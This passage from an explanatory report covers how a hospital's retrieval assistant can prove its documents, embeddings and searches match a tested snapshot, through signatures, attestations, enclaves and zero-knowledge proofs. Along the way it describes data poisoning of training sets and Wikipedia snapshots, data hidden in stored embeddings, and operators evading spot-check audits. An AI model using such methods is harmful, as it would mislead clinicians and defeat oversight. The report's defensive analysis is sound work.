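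The hospital needs a new index when it changes the embedding model or the chunking, and it should normally build one for each monthly release. Douze and colleagues note that IVF becomes less efficient if the contents change so much that the old clusters no longer fit. They also say that Faiss cannot delete or alter entries in an HNSW index. If the hospital urgently corrects a gentamicin dose and only adds the new passage, the old dose stays in such an index, and the hospital has to exclude the old passage from every search or rebuild the index.

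After any rebuild, staff can rerun the test searches on both indexes and retest answers only where the retrieved passages or their order changed. The hospital could also avoid differences between builds by using exact search, which compares each question with every embedding. A server can do this for a million embeddings in well under a second. The hospital would then have no network or clusters to preserve, but would still need to record the embedding model, precision and hardware.

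## What signed provenance shows about a document

Freezing the documents and the index preserves forged guidelines along with genuine ones. To find a forgery, the hospital needs evidence of where each document came from.

"Verified" can refer to four properties. A document has integrity if its bytes are the same as at some earlier point, and authenticity if the party named on it issued it. Custody means someone can account for every processing step between the issuer and the passage in the prompt. Truth means the content is correct, which for a guideline includes being current.

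A hash check can establish only integrity, meaning that a file matches the expected hash. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes software that checks a language model's file this way before running it. The check can't identify who supplied the expected hash, so the software labels its report "integrity_only". If a forger sends the hospital a false guideline together with its hash, the guideline will also pass a hash check.

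### Signatures, timestamps and logs

A digital signature links a file to the holder of a key. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The publisher's software computes the signature from the file and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual security requirement that an attacker who has seen many signed messages still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new one.

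The hospital also has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. For this it relies on a certificate, which a certificate authority signs to confirm whose key it is. A second authority may vouch for the first, and so on up to one that the hospital already trusts. Whoever chooses the list of trusted authorities therefore decides whose signatures the hospital accepts.

A signature has no reliable date, because signers can set their own clocks. To get one, the hospital can send the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. C2PA, a standards group, calls the result "proof of existence". It shows that the file existed by that time, though the file could be much older. A timestamp can also show that a signature was made before a key was stolen. For example, if somebody steals the publisher's key in May, a signature timestamped in January was made before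 the theft.

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can only add to. It uses a Merkle tree, like the one that identifies the corpus. The operator regularly publishes a signed root and can prove that each new tree contains everything in the previous one, so removing or altering an entry makes the proof fail. An operator could still show different logs to different people, but they would discover this by comparing roots. Nobody checks whether the entries are true. The log is useful mainly because publishers can watch it for signatures they did not make.

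### The parts of an attestation

A signature alone doesn't explain what the signer meant by it. A pharmacist who signs a protocol may have written it, checked it or only received it. An attestation states this explicitly. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe the common format, which comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in producing software. The hospital could use it to record how it extracted the text of a guideline:

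| Part | Purpose | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Identifies the file by its hash | Hash of the extracted text |
| Type of statement | Tells software how to read the content | "Document parsing" |
| Content | Makes the claim | Hash of the original PDF, parser version, settings, time |
| Signer | Takes responsibility for the claim | The hospital's document intake service |

Software publishers already routinely publish signed provenance with their files. For example, the download page for *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, Encypher's library for attaching signed metadata to text, shows an in-toto attestation for each file. Each attestation includes the file's hash, is labelled as a record of publication, and lists an automated workflow in Encypher's account as the publisher.

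The page also lists the attestation's entry number in the public log of Sigstore, a signing service. Sigstore links short-lived keys to identities that people already have, such as email accounts, so developers don't have to guard a key for years. Another project, SLSA, uses the in-toto format to describe software builds and defines levels of assurance for these records.

Kainan and Hershman warn that a valid signature does not show that the claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. The hospital's intake service could correctly attest the hash of an extracted text without mentioning that the parser had skipped three pages.

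### One guideline from publisher to embedding

Suppose a national body publishes its gentamicin guideline as a signed PDF. The hospital downloads the file, checks the signature and keeps both. At this point the publisher's signature covers every byte of the file.

It stops applying at the next step. The parser extracts the text into a new file with different bytes, and the publisher never signed that file. Balan and colleagues describe the same problem with photographs. Cropping a picture invalidates the camera's signature, and if the editing software signs the new version, viewers have to trust the editing software. The hospital must make its own statements from this point on:

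| Item | Does the publisher's signature cover it? | What the hospital must attest |
|---|---|---|
| Signed PDF | Yes | Source address, download time, result of the signature check |
| Extracted text | No | Hashes of the PDF and the text, parser version and settings |
| Twenty chunks | No | Hashes of the text and each chunk, chunk length and overlap |
| Twenty embeddings | No | Hashes of each chunk and its embedding, embedding model |

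The input hash in each statement must match the output hash in the previous one. An auditor can then trace a passage in the nurse's answer back to the PDF and the publisher's signature. With in-toto, the hospital can also specify who may carry out each step and in what order, and reject documents that were processed differently. If the hospital changes its parser and forgets to attest the new text, the auditor can't verify that the text came from the PDF, although the PDF's signature remains valid.

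If the parser always produces the same text from the same file, an auditor can rerun it and compare hashes instead of relying on the hospital's word. A match confirms that nobody altered the text afterwards, but a parser that drops the column headings of a dosing table will drop them again, so somebody still has to compare the text with the PDF. Rerunning is less useful for embeddings. Suzuki found that the same model can produce slightly different numbers on another type of GPU, so a signed record of the original embedding is more valuable there.

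Publishers could shorten the chain by signing a Merkle root computed over their individual recommendations. If the hospital then indexed each recommendation as one chunk, a short membership proof would connect the chunk directly to the publisher's signature. The auditor would no longer have to trust the parser or the chunking software. However, publishers would have to supply each recommendation as separate text in a fixed encoding, as well as in a PDF.

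### Atlas and records made by hardware

An intruder who controls the hospital's intake server could alter a guideline and sign a false record of how it was processed. *Atlas*, a 2025 framework from Intel Labs, is designed to make this harder. It records a machine learning model's lifecycle from data preparation to deployment. (It is unrelated to the Atlas retrieval model tested on Wikipedia.)

*Atlas* runs each processing step in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from other programs, including those of the machine's operator. The hardware measures the software running there. A monitoring program hashes the step's inputs and outputs and signs the record with a key generated inside the environment. Each record includes the hashes of its inputs' records, which links the records in a chain, and the program sends them all to a transparency log based on Sigstore's. Before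 the next step uses a file, a verification service checks the signatures, the file's hash, the software that ran and the earlier links in the chain.

The Intel team tested a prototype on two training pipelines, one for adapting the language model BERT and the other for adapting a reranker, a model that reorders search results. The prototype added less than 8% overhead to training, mostly from generating the records, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. The tests, which the team calls preliminary, didn't include a document corpus, so the overhead of parsing and indexing the hospital's files this way is unknown.

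The hospital could probably protect parsing and chunking more easily than embedding, because the first two steps usually run on ordinary processors and the team reports that support for attesting GPUs is still limited. The design also assumes that whoever runs the log is honest and that the hardware has no known flaws. If the parser is bad, running it in a trusted environment documents how the text was produced but does not correct the errors.

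### Signed embeddings

Embeddings need separate protection because people can't read them. A pharmacist might notice an altered sentence in a protocol, but nobody would notice a change in a list of 1,024 numbers. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) shows that an insider could hide confidential data in stored embeddings while searches continued to look normal. None of the seven storage products it surveyed appeared to check embeddings for tampering by default.

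The proposed defence, VectorPin, signs a small record for each embedding as soon as the embedding model produces it. The record contains the hash of the chunk's text, the hash of the embedding, the name of the model, the time and the identifier of the signing key. The software normalises the text with NFC before hashing it. NFC is a milder form of Unicode normalisation than NFKC, so it keeps the superscript in 10⁹.

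A later check distinguishes between an altered embedding, a different text, an unexpected model and an unknown key. The hospital can respond differently to each. For example, it can quarantine an altered embedding immediately but first check for a routine update if only the text differs. Wanger argues that the scheme catches any change to an embedding after signing, because the change gives a different hash. This argument is based on the scheme's design, not on a measured detection rate.

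It doesn't catch everything the hospital might worry about:

- If somebody alters a guideline before the model embeds it, the record will be valid for the altered text. The same applies if an intruder controls the signing service or steals its key.
- A record can be copied to another collection along with its text and embedding, and will still pass unless the hospital included a collection identifier in it.
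- If somebody deletes a chunk together with its record, nothing remains to check. The hospital would notice only by comparing the collection with a manifest or a Merkle root.

Wanger suggests that a live service could check only the signature and leave the full comparison to periodic audits. But the signature covers the record, so this check would accept an altered text if it came with a genuine record. The hospital would do better to run the full check on all five passages before they enter the prompt.

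Signing and checking embeddings takes little computation. *VectorPin*, ThirdKey's description of its own tool, gives about 35 microseconds to sign an embedding of 3,072 numbers on a laptop and 42 to 79 microseconds to check one fully, depending on the programming language. At those speeds, signing a million chunks would take 35 seconds of computation, checking them all would take about a minute, and checking five passages would take less than half a millisecond. The records would take up roughly 400 MB, a tenth of the space for the embeddings.

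Keeping the software working may cost more. ThirdKey described version 0.1 as an alpha release and has since moved to a second version of the record format, incompatible with the first. Anyone checking older records needs a separate legacy program, so the hospital should archive a working copy of it with the March snapshot. The scheme is also unsuitable for indexes that keep only compressed embeddings, because the original numbers are no longer there to hash.

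### C2PA for text and PDF

For documents from outside, the hospital depends on what publishers sign. PDF has long had a signature format. Under a newer standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a file carries a signed record of its origin and editing history, known as Content Credentials.

The C2PA standard, best known for images, audio and video, now also covers text. C2PA lists plain text documents among the file types added in version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) dates to 5 January 2026. According to Encypher, version 2.4 defines three methods for attaching a provenance record to text. A web page can carry the record, or a link to it, in its header. Markdown files and source code can hold a reference in a comment or an opening block. In plain text, software converts the record into invisible characters at the end of the text. PDF files can carry records too,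 according to an overview by imgkey, and publishers can store a record separately from the file.

Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, object that the plain-text method uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules. They accept that it is unlikely to disrupt search or the display of text. It could still cause trouble in a retrieval system, because each byte of the record becomes one invisible character. A 10 KB record would add about 10,000 characters to the end of a guideline, which could fill several chunks. The hospital's software should check the record, then remove it before splitting the text into chunks.

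C2PA links most records to files by a hash, which stops matching after any edit. It also allows looser links, such as watermarks and fingerprints, that survive moderate changes. These could help the hospital find the original of a reformatted guideline, but they might also match a copy with an altered dose.

C2PA maintains a list of accepted certificate authorities to decide which signers to trust. The list became official with version 2.0 in January 2024 and is now part of a programme that tests products for conformance (C2PA, 2025).

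There seems to be no public count of how many publishers sign their guidelines or other text documents. The adopters that Balan and colleagues name are camera manufacturers, makers of creative software and companies whose models generate images. Most outside documents will probably reach the hospital without a C2PA record.

### What the agencies recommend

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published in May by the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies (CISA and the FBI) and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives advice on protecting the data behind AI systems. It recommends using authoritative sources where possible, checking hashes during storage and transfer, and keeping a signed, append-only database of where data came from and how it changed. It also recommends that the original data be signed and that whoever revises it sign the new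 version.

The advice on signatures refers to data for training, fine-tuning and other processes that change a model's parameters. As worded, it doesn't cover the hospital's documents, because adding a guideline to a searched corpus changes no parameters. The broader advice on provenance does cover them, since it includes data for operating AI systems as well as training them. The reasons for signing apply equally to both kinds of data.

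The agencies recommend quantum-resistant signatures, but VectorPin uses Ed25519, which is not quantum-resistant. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic announced are another reason to prefer NIST's post-quantum standards. Replacing the signatures one for one would require much more storage. Even the shortest signature in SLH-DSA, one of those standards, takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so a million would take nearly 8 GB. The hospital could instead sign a single Merkle root computed over all the embedding records.

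On content credentials, NSA quotes an explanation that such metadata does not by itself tell anyone whether content is true.

### Four difficult documents

The hospital's gentamicin guideline could pass a signature check even if it were wrong, outdated or forged, and a good guideline could have no signature.

| Document | Signature check | Did the named publisher issue it? | Is it correct today? |
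|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine guideline with a mistake | Passes | Yes | No |
| Genuine guideline since replaced | Passes | Yes | No longer |
| False guideline signed with a stolen key | Passes | No | No |
| Accurate web page without a signature | Nothing to check | Probably | Yes |

Suppose the publisher printed an interval of 24 hours between doses instead of the intended 48. Every provenance record would still be valid, and only a clinician or a comparison with other sources could reveal the mistake. Once the publisher announces a correction, the hospital can use the records to trace the PDF to its twenty chunks and, if it logs its answers, to every nurse who received an answer based on them.

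The signature on an old edition of a guideline remains valid after the guideline is replaced, so the hospital needs a second signed statement identifying the current edition. Software update systems often use a signed list of current versions that expires after a short time, so a computer that can't get a fresh list can detect that its information may be out of date. Guideline publishers could issue similar lists, and the hospital could check them daily.

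A forger who steals the publisher's key can produce signatures that are mathematically indistinguishable from the publisher's. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting only documents whose signatures appear in a transparency log. The forger would then have to log the false guideline's signature where the publisher could see it, warn everyone and have the certificate revoked. This works only if the publisher watches the log, and even then a nurse may see the false dose before the warning arrives. Once the theft is known, trusted timestamps would let the hospital keep documents that the publisher signed before it and recheck only the later ones. The time in a VectorPin record would not be enough, because the signer supplies it.

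When the hospital downloads the unsigned page, its browser can confirm that it is connected to the publisher's website, but this leaves no signature that an auditor could check later. The hospital can make its own attestation giving the address, the time, the hash and the name of the pharmacist who reviewed the page. This establishes integrity and custody from the download onwards, but the auditor has to trust the hospital about where the page came from.

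### Provenance as an entry requirement

The hospital could refuse any document without a valid signature from an approved publisher. Staff can't closely read 500 changed documents every day, but a computer can check 500 signatures in well under a second. A forger would also have to steal a key or deceive an approved publisher rather than just imitate a letterhead. RAND's *Data Provenance* similarly recommends trust filters and scores for retrieval systems, so that models draw only on vetted documents.

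The objection is that such filters favour large publishers. RAND's signals for scoring sources include citation counts and institutional affiliation, which a national agency has and a small specialist clinic may lack. Signing also requires certificates, software and people who know how to protect a key. A strict rule could exclude the best available advice on a rare disease and still admit a mistake from a well-known publisher.

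Sigstore makes signing easier for a small group, which can use an identity it already has. But the hospital learns only that a certain email account signed the document, and it still has to decide whether to trust the person behind the account. For web data in general, NSA considers choosing trusted domains to be ad hoc and insufficient, and suggests accepting content that appears on many separate sites. That would help a small publisher whose advice others have repeated, but not one that is alone in covering a subject. It can also lead to accepting an error that many sites have copied.

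A fairer rule would use signatures to decide how much checking a document needs. Documents from approved signers would go through automatic checks and spot checks, while pharmacists would review unsigned documents and sign them for the hospital. These would include the hospital's own protocols, which no outside publisher could sign. But if 400 of the 500 daily changes were unsigned and each review took five minutes, pharmacists would spend about 33 hours a day on reviews. The hospital would have to reserve full review for high-risk subjects such as dosing, and small publishers would still wait longer than large ones for their corrections to reach the nurses.

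## Checking that the live service uses the tested snapshot

The hospital can give its auditor the Merkle root of the 1 March corpus and the hash of the frozen index. These identify the collection the testers used, but they don't control which collection the software opens when a nurse asks a question in June.

The problem is harder if an outside company (the operator) runs the search. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator could answer from an old snapshot, skip steps that need a lot of computation, search less of the index than it promised or move some results up the ranking. The customer sees only a short list of passages, so it is unlikely to notice.

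Membership proofs can show that the five passages used for an answer came from the March corpus, but not that the agreed search would have returned them. An operator could leave out the renal dosing protocol, return five weaker passages from the same corpus and still pass the check.

### Whom the auditor has to trust

Four kinds of evidence could close the gap, and each requires trust in someone or something different.

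| Evidence | What the auditor must trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's signed log | The operator | False entries |
| The auditor's spot checks | The operator, for every question nobody checks | Rare faults |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software | Flaws in the chip or the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Everything outside the search |

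A signed log takes little work to add and can reveal accidental errors. If every entry includes the hash of the index in use, the log can trigger an alarm when a fault makes the service revert to an old index. But the operator can still sign a false entry. Commercial services don't yet offer such logs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that all four had ways to record retrieved sources and citations, but none made those records tamper-evident.

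For a spot check, the auditor keeps a copy of the frozen index, sends the service some ordinary-looking questions and compares the passages it returns with those from the copy. If the operator answers 1% of questions from the wrong index, and the passages always differ, 100 random checks would miss the fault 37% of the time and 300 would miss it 5% of the time. In practice the auditor needs more checks, because two versions of a corpus often return the same passages. An operator who recognises the auditor's questions can also evade the check by answering those questions from the frozen index.

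An auditor can spot-check the files as well as the search. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the organisation under audit signs a hash of its complete file list. An AI agent working for the auditor then requests files. Software hashes each requested file and stops the audit if the hash doesn't match the list. This confirms that the organisation still has the listed files, but not that its live service searches them.

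### How hardware attests a running service

The trusted execution environments that protect document processing can also protect a live search. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a user can check what is running inside one, also called an enclave:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key.
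2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The resulting hashes are the measurement.
3. The user sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the number and the measurement, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The user compares the measurement with the value expected for the approved software. Anyone can work out that value from the source code if building the same source always produces the same bytes.

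The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, which prevents the operator from reading or secretly changing it. To cheat, the operator would need the chip maker's help or a flaw in the system. Researchers have found such flaws, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on protected hardware published in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) also points out that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the approved search program contains a rule to use last month's index after a fault, the attestation stays valid when the program follows that rule, so someone has to read the program first to check for such rules.

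The hospital's index needs its own measurement because the program loads it after starting. The program could copy the index and the chunks into protected memory, hash them, and stop if the hashes differ from those of the tested snapshot. It could then attach to each answer a signed statement listing the snapshot, the question and the passages. The enclave can create a signing key pair when it starts, include the public key in one hardware report and sign every statement with the private key, so each answer doesn't need its own full report.

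*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time it takes to hash a large collection this way. The test program calculated statistics on BookCorpus, a collection of books that took up 5.5 GB of memory. Loading everything into protected memory and hashing it once took about three seconds, in a job of more than five hours. When the data stayed on an ordinary disk, the program had to hash each record as it read it, because the operator could alter a file between the check and its use. The job then took 577 minutes instead of 332. The paper reports the overhead as 42.5%, which is the added time as a share of the longer run. As a share of the original time, it is 74%.

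The hospital's 5 GB of documents and 4 GB of embeddings would fit easily in this prototype's 128 GB of memory, so hashing them at startup should take only seconds. The hospital could also put the search in an enclave and leave the language model outside, so it would not need a protected GPU.

### Attesting a whole safety test

Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to link a safety test to the service that people later use. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, so neither sees the other's model or test questions. The enclave runs the test, signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, test code and test data, and publishes the record in a transparency log.

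When the model goes into service, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If the hashes differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise, each reply comes with a signed statement that connects the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result. A user can check this statement without trusting the company that runs the model.

The design doesn't measure a searched corpus, so the hospital would have to add the corpus root, the index hash and the search settings to both the test record and the statement that accompanies each reply. Without them, the assistant could pass every check while answering from documents that nobody had tested.

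The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, because these enclaves have limited memory and no GPU.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

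The enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU at the table's prices. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, partly because it required a larger rented machine, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary processor, not the enclave.

GPUs with their own protected mode have since removed much of this overhead. Trask and colleagues ran private safety prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, inside an enclave with an NVIDIA H100. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA rather than their own pilot. The legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

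The pilot still required considerable trust in Google, which supplied the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. They knew about these limits and accepted them. Customers of ordinary commercial services can verify less, because none of the four vendors that Ansari reviewed offered attested inference through its API.

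### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. An operator with licensed or confidential documents could use one to prove that it searched them correctly without handing over the index. Attested hardware has to be running when a user asks the question, but the operator can produce a zero-knowledge proof later, and only if somebody disputes the result.

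To make such a proof, software first turns the search into equations. Suppose the search has to choose between two values, x₀ and x₁, and b records the choice:

b(b − 1) = 0

y = (1 − b)x₀ + bx₁

The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1, and the second makes the output y equal to the chosen value. A complete search needs hundreds of thousands of these equations. The operator's software fills in all the private values and commits to them, which prevents it from changing them later. It then has to answer a few random checks on combinations of the values. If any equation is false, the checks will almost certainly fail. Random masking keeps the answers from revealing the values.

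The proof's equations have to be the same for every question, so they must include both branches of a decision and then select one, whereas an ordinary program can skip the branch it doesn't need. Proving a search therefore takes far more work than running it.

### V3DB

Qiu and colleagues designed V3DB around an IVF index, which sorts embeddings into clusters. To save space, the index splits each embedding into blocks and replaces each block with the ID of the most similar entry in a table called a codebook. With eight blocks and 256 entries per codebook, an embedding takes eight bytes.

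Clusters normally differ in size, which would change the equations from one question to the next. V3DB therefore gives every cluster the same number of slots, moves some embeddings out of overfull clusters and fills the empty slots with dummy entries. Before answering any questions, the operator publishes a commitment consisting of a hash of the codebooks and a Merkle root over the cluster centres and all the slots. Each update to the collection needs a new commitment.

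The search always follows the same five steps:

1. Calculate the distance from the question's embedding to every cluster centre.
2. Select the nearest clusters.
3. For each selected cluster, build tables of distances between the question and the codebook entries.
4. Estimate the distance to each item in those clusters by adding up entries from the tables.
5. Return the k items with the smallest distances.

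If a customer challenges a result, the operator produces a proof that running these steps on the committed snapshot gives exactly the list it returned. The customer can check the proof with only the question's embedding, the commitment and the list.

Sorting is expensive to express in equations, so V3DB sorts outside the proof and then proves that the sorted list is right. To show that lists x and y contain the same numbers, it checks this equation at a random value α:

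(α − x₁)(α − x₂)...(α − xₙ) = (α − y₁)(α − y₂)...(α − yₙ)

If the distances are 7, 3 and 9, the sorted list is 3, 7 and 9, and both sides equal 21 when α is 10. If the operator changes the 7 in the sorted list to an 8, that list's side becomes 14. The real α comes from a very large range, so a false list has almost no chance of passing. The proof then needs to check only that the first k distances are in order and that none of the others is smaller than the kth.

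This method accounts for most of the main reported gains. Proving one search with 65,536 slots took 24 seconds, while Qiu and colleagues' own more direct version took 527 seconds, 22 times as long. Peak memory fell by 40%, from 747 GiB to 447 GiB, which is still far more than an ordinary server has. The test machine had 256 processor cores and 1 TiB of memory. Checking a proof took about 11 milliseconds.

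### Atlas (verifiable search)

V3DB avoids HNSW because each step through HNSW's network of links depends on the previous one. *Atlas* (verifiable search), a 2026 system unrelated to the two others of that name, proves HNSW searches directly. It combines the upper layers into one network and gives every search a fixed budget of steps. A search that reaches the limit returns the best results it has found.

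The proof also has to show that every link and embedding along the path belongs to the committed index. *Atlas* (verifiable search) reads the whole index once, when the operator builds it, whereas a simple method would read it for each question. The work needed for each proof therefore depends mainly on the length of the search. Increasing the index from one million to 100 million items raised the proving time only from 0.8 to 2.0 seconds.

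The table compares the two systems on standard sets of a million image descriptions. The last column shows how often the search ranked the true nearest item first.

| System and setting | Numbers per item | Time to prove one search | Nearest item ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, cheaper | 128 | 6.4 s | 45% |
| V3DB, more accurate | 128 | 29 s | 50% |
| *Atlas* (verifiable search) | 128 | 0.8 s | Over 90% |
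| V3DB, cheaper | 960 | 13 s | 15% |
| V3DB, more accurate | 960 | 264 s | 19% |
| *Atlas* (verifiable search) | 960 | 37 s | Over 90% |

The machines differed, but *Atlas* (verifiable search) ran on fewer cores (96). V3DB's low accuracy comes mainly from the compressed index, since an ordinary search with the same settings was about as accurate. On the set with 128 numbers per item, an *Atlas* proof is 16.5 kB and takes 40 milliseconds to check. With 960 numbers per item, it is 75.5 kB and takes almost two seconds.

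The hospital's embeddings each have 1,024 numbers, so 0.8 seconds is too optimistic. A better guide is a test of *Atlas* (verifiable search) in a complete question-answering system that also used text embeddings of 1,024 numbers. At the setting that gave the best answers, each proof took 13.3 seconds. Reducing the embeddings to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

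If the assistant answers 2,000 questions a day, proving every search would take over seven hours of computing a day, while proving 20 chosen at random would take less than five minutes. The auditor can choose the 20 after the service has answered, so the operator can't prepare for them. If 1% of the answers used passages that the agreed search would not have returned, 15 days of these checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

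This works only if the operator can't change the list afterwards. Otherwise, the operator could answer from the wrong index and later prove a correct search. The hospital should store the returned passages itself or require a signed copy with each answer. The contract should also count a refusal to produce a proof as a failed check, because neither system can force the operator to produce one.

The hospital would also have to run its safety test with the provable version of the search. Rounded embeddings, fixed step budgets and rearranged clusters can all change the results, so a March test of ordinary HNSW would not fully cover a service using one of these systems.

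*Atlas* (verifiable search) still requires some trust, because it depends on public parameters that somebody generated from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Such parameters usually come from a joint procedure that is safe if at least one participant destroys their part of the secret. V3DB's proofs are based on hash functions and don't need such a secret.

### What the proofs leave open

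Neither system proves that the embedding it starts from represents the nurse's question. An operator could substitute an embedding that leads to the passages it prefers and still prove the search correct. The hospital can prevent this by computing the embedding itself. If it only checks the operator's embedding, it has to allow for small numerical differences between types of GPU.

The proof also doesn't establish which commitment is approved. An operator could commit to both the March index and an outdated one, then answer from either with a valid proof. Qiu and colleagues leave this to signed notices or transparency logs. The hospital could print the approved commitment in each release statement and reject proofs that refer to any other commitment.

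A committed index may not match its documents, either. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) stresses that the embeddings decide which passages a search returns. Somebody could attach the text of the gentamicin protocol to an embedding that is far from any dosing question. The search would then run correctly but miss the protocol, and the proof would still be valid. If the commitment covers the same index that the hospital tested, this fault was at least present during the test, although the test questions may not have revealed it. The same applies to a wrong dose in the document.

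A proof of search does not cover what the model does with the passages. The model could receive the right protocol and still misstate the dose. Zero-knowledge proofs of a language model's computation exist for small models, but Ansari finds that for the most capable ones they cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use. *LatentAudit* (2026) compares the model's internal activity with the retrieved evidence to score how closely the answer follows that evidence. It offers a narrower proof, that the score was calculated correctly, but it needs access to the model's internals, and a correctly calculated score can still misjudge an answer. Attested hardware is currently the more practical choice for the model, though pharmacists would still need to check a sample of the answers against the passages.

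## Web sources that change or cannot be copied

The hospital has its own copies of its 50,000 documents, so it can hash them, store them and test against them again. It might also let the assistant search the web, because a drug regulator may publish a safety warning days before anyone adds it to the corpus. The same methods are harder to apply to web pages, which change without notice. Even a page that looks the same on two visits may arrive as different bytes. The search engine belongs to another company, and the hospital cannot see its index.

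### Pages that change or disappear

The simplest record of a web page is its address. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how well such records remain reliable over time in image datasets used to train AI models. Because of storage costs, copyright or privacy, many of these datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites.

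For one collection, Conceptual Captions, the team still had the 3.3 million images as downloaded in 2018. When they tried the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the original collection, matched their original hashes. More than half of the collection had changed.

Most changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize images or save them in a new format. The team looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. Among domains with more than ten images, they found only one, and it served advertisements. Rejecting every mismatch would therefore keep out replaced images but would also discard 1.8 million others, nearly all of them probably usable. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could design an image to pass it.

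A larger collection, LAION-400M, shows why it helps to keep the original bytes. Nobody had saved them, so the team could compare only numerical summaries of the images. About 175 million of the 408 million images appeared to have changed by April 2022, five months after the reference version, and 183 million by August. If the images had been changing at a steady rate, the number should have grown much more over those four months. Some of the apparent changes may come from how people downloaded or processed the images, but it is hard to tell without the originals.

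Keeping a complete copy prevents this kind of loss, but the copy may contain an error that the live site has since corrected. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of all its articles. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into such a copy, even if volunteers soon removed the edits from the live articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

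The team worked from public edit histories and made no edits. They call the English figure conservative, but it doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive users, which would probably keep a real attacker well below it. Even a much lower figure would matter to the hospital, because a frozen copy preserves any false dose it contains.

### One archived page, many hashes

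Public web archives, such as the Internet Archive, are a possible source of fixed copies. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested whether outsiders can use hashes to check that those copies stay the same. They downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. For each download, they computed a single hash covering the page and everything embedded in it, such as images and scripts.

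An archived page should not change, so its 39 hashes should all match, but 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash. About one in six of those, roughly 2,350 pages, produced a different hash every time.

The hash of an archived page can change mainly because of how archives display their pages. Visitors usually can't download the stored file, only a page that the archive's software assembles on request. The software adds a banner, which may contain current information, and changes the links to point to other archived files. If the archive has no copy of an image from the exact moment of capture, the software uses the one nearest in time, which can change as the archive gains or loses files. Scripts in the page run again on each visit and may produce random results. One archived NASA page about carbon dioxide has 201 images, 19 scripts and three style sheets, and a change in any of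 them changes the hash.

The study shows that an outsider using an ordinary hash can't distinguish tampering from the normal workings of the display software. This isn't evidence that archives tamper with what they store.

The hospital can avoid the problem by hashing its own saved copy of each page. When the assistant downloads a page, its software can save the response exactly as it arrived in WARC, a file format that web archives already use. Hashing the stored file doesn't run scripts or change links, so the hash will be the same in June as in March.

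Websites can compress the same page in different ways, so two tools may store different bytes for identical content. The hospital should therefore also hash the extracted text that goes into the prompt. The saved response must be the one the model read. If the software downloads the page again to make the record, it may save a different page.

A matching hash shows that the capture hasn't changed, but not that the website ever sent it. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) partly addresses this problem. It proposed publishing a small file of hashes for each archived page, about 2% of the page's size, and storing copies of that file in several independent archives. The design hashed pages as displayed, a method the later study found unreliable, but the hospital could deposit the hashes of its stored captures in the same way. It would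 then be hard to alter a capture later without detection.

The hospital could support its account of where a page came from by asking a public archive to save the same page at the same time and then comparing the text. A mismatch would not prove fraud, because a website can show archiving software different content than it shows other visitors.

### Search results that nobody else can check

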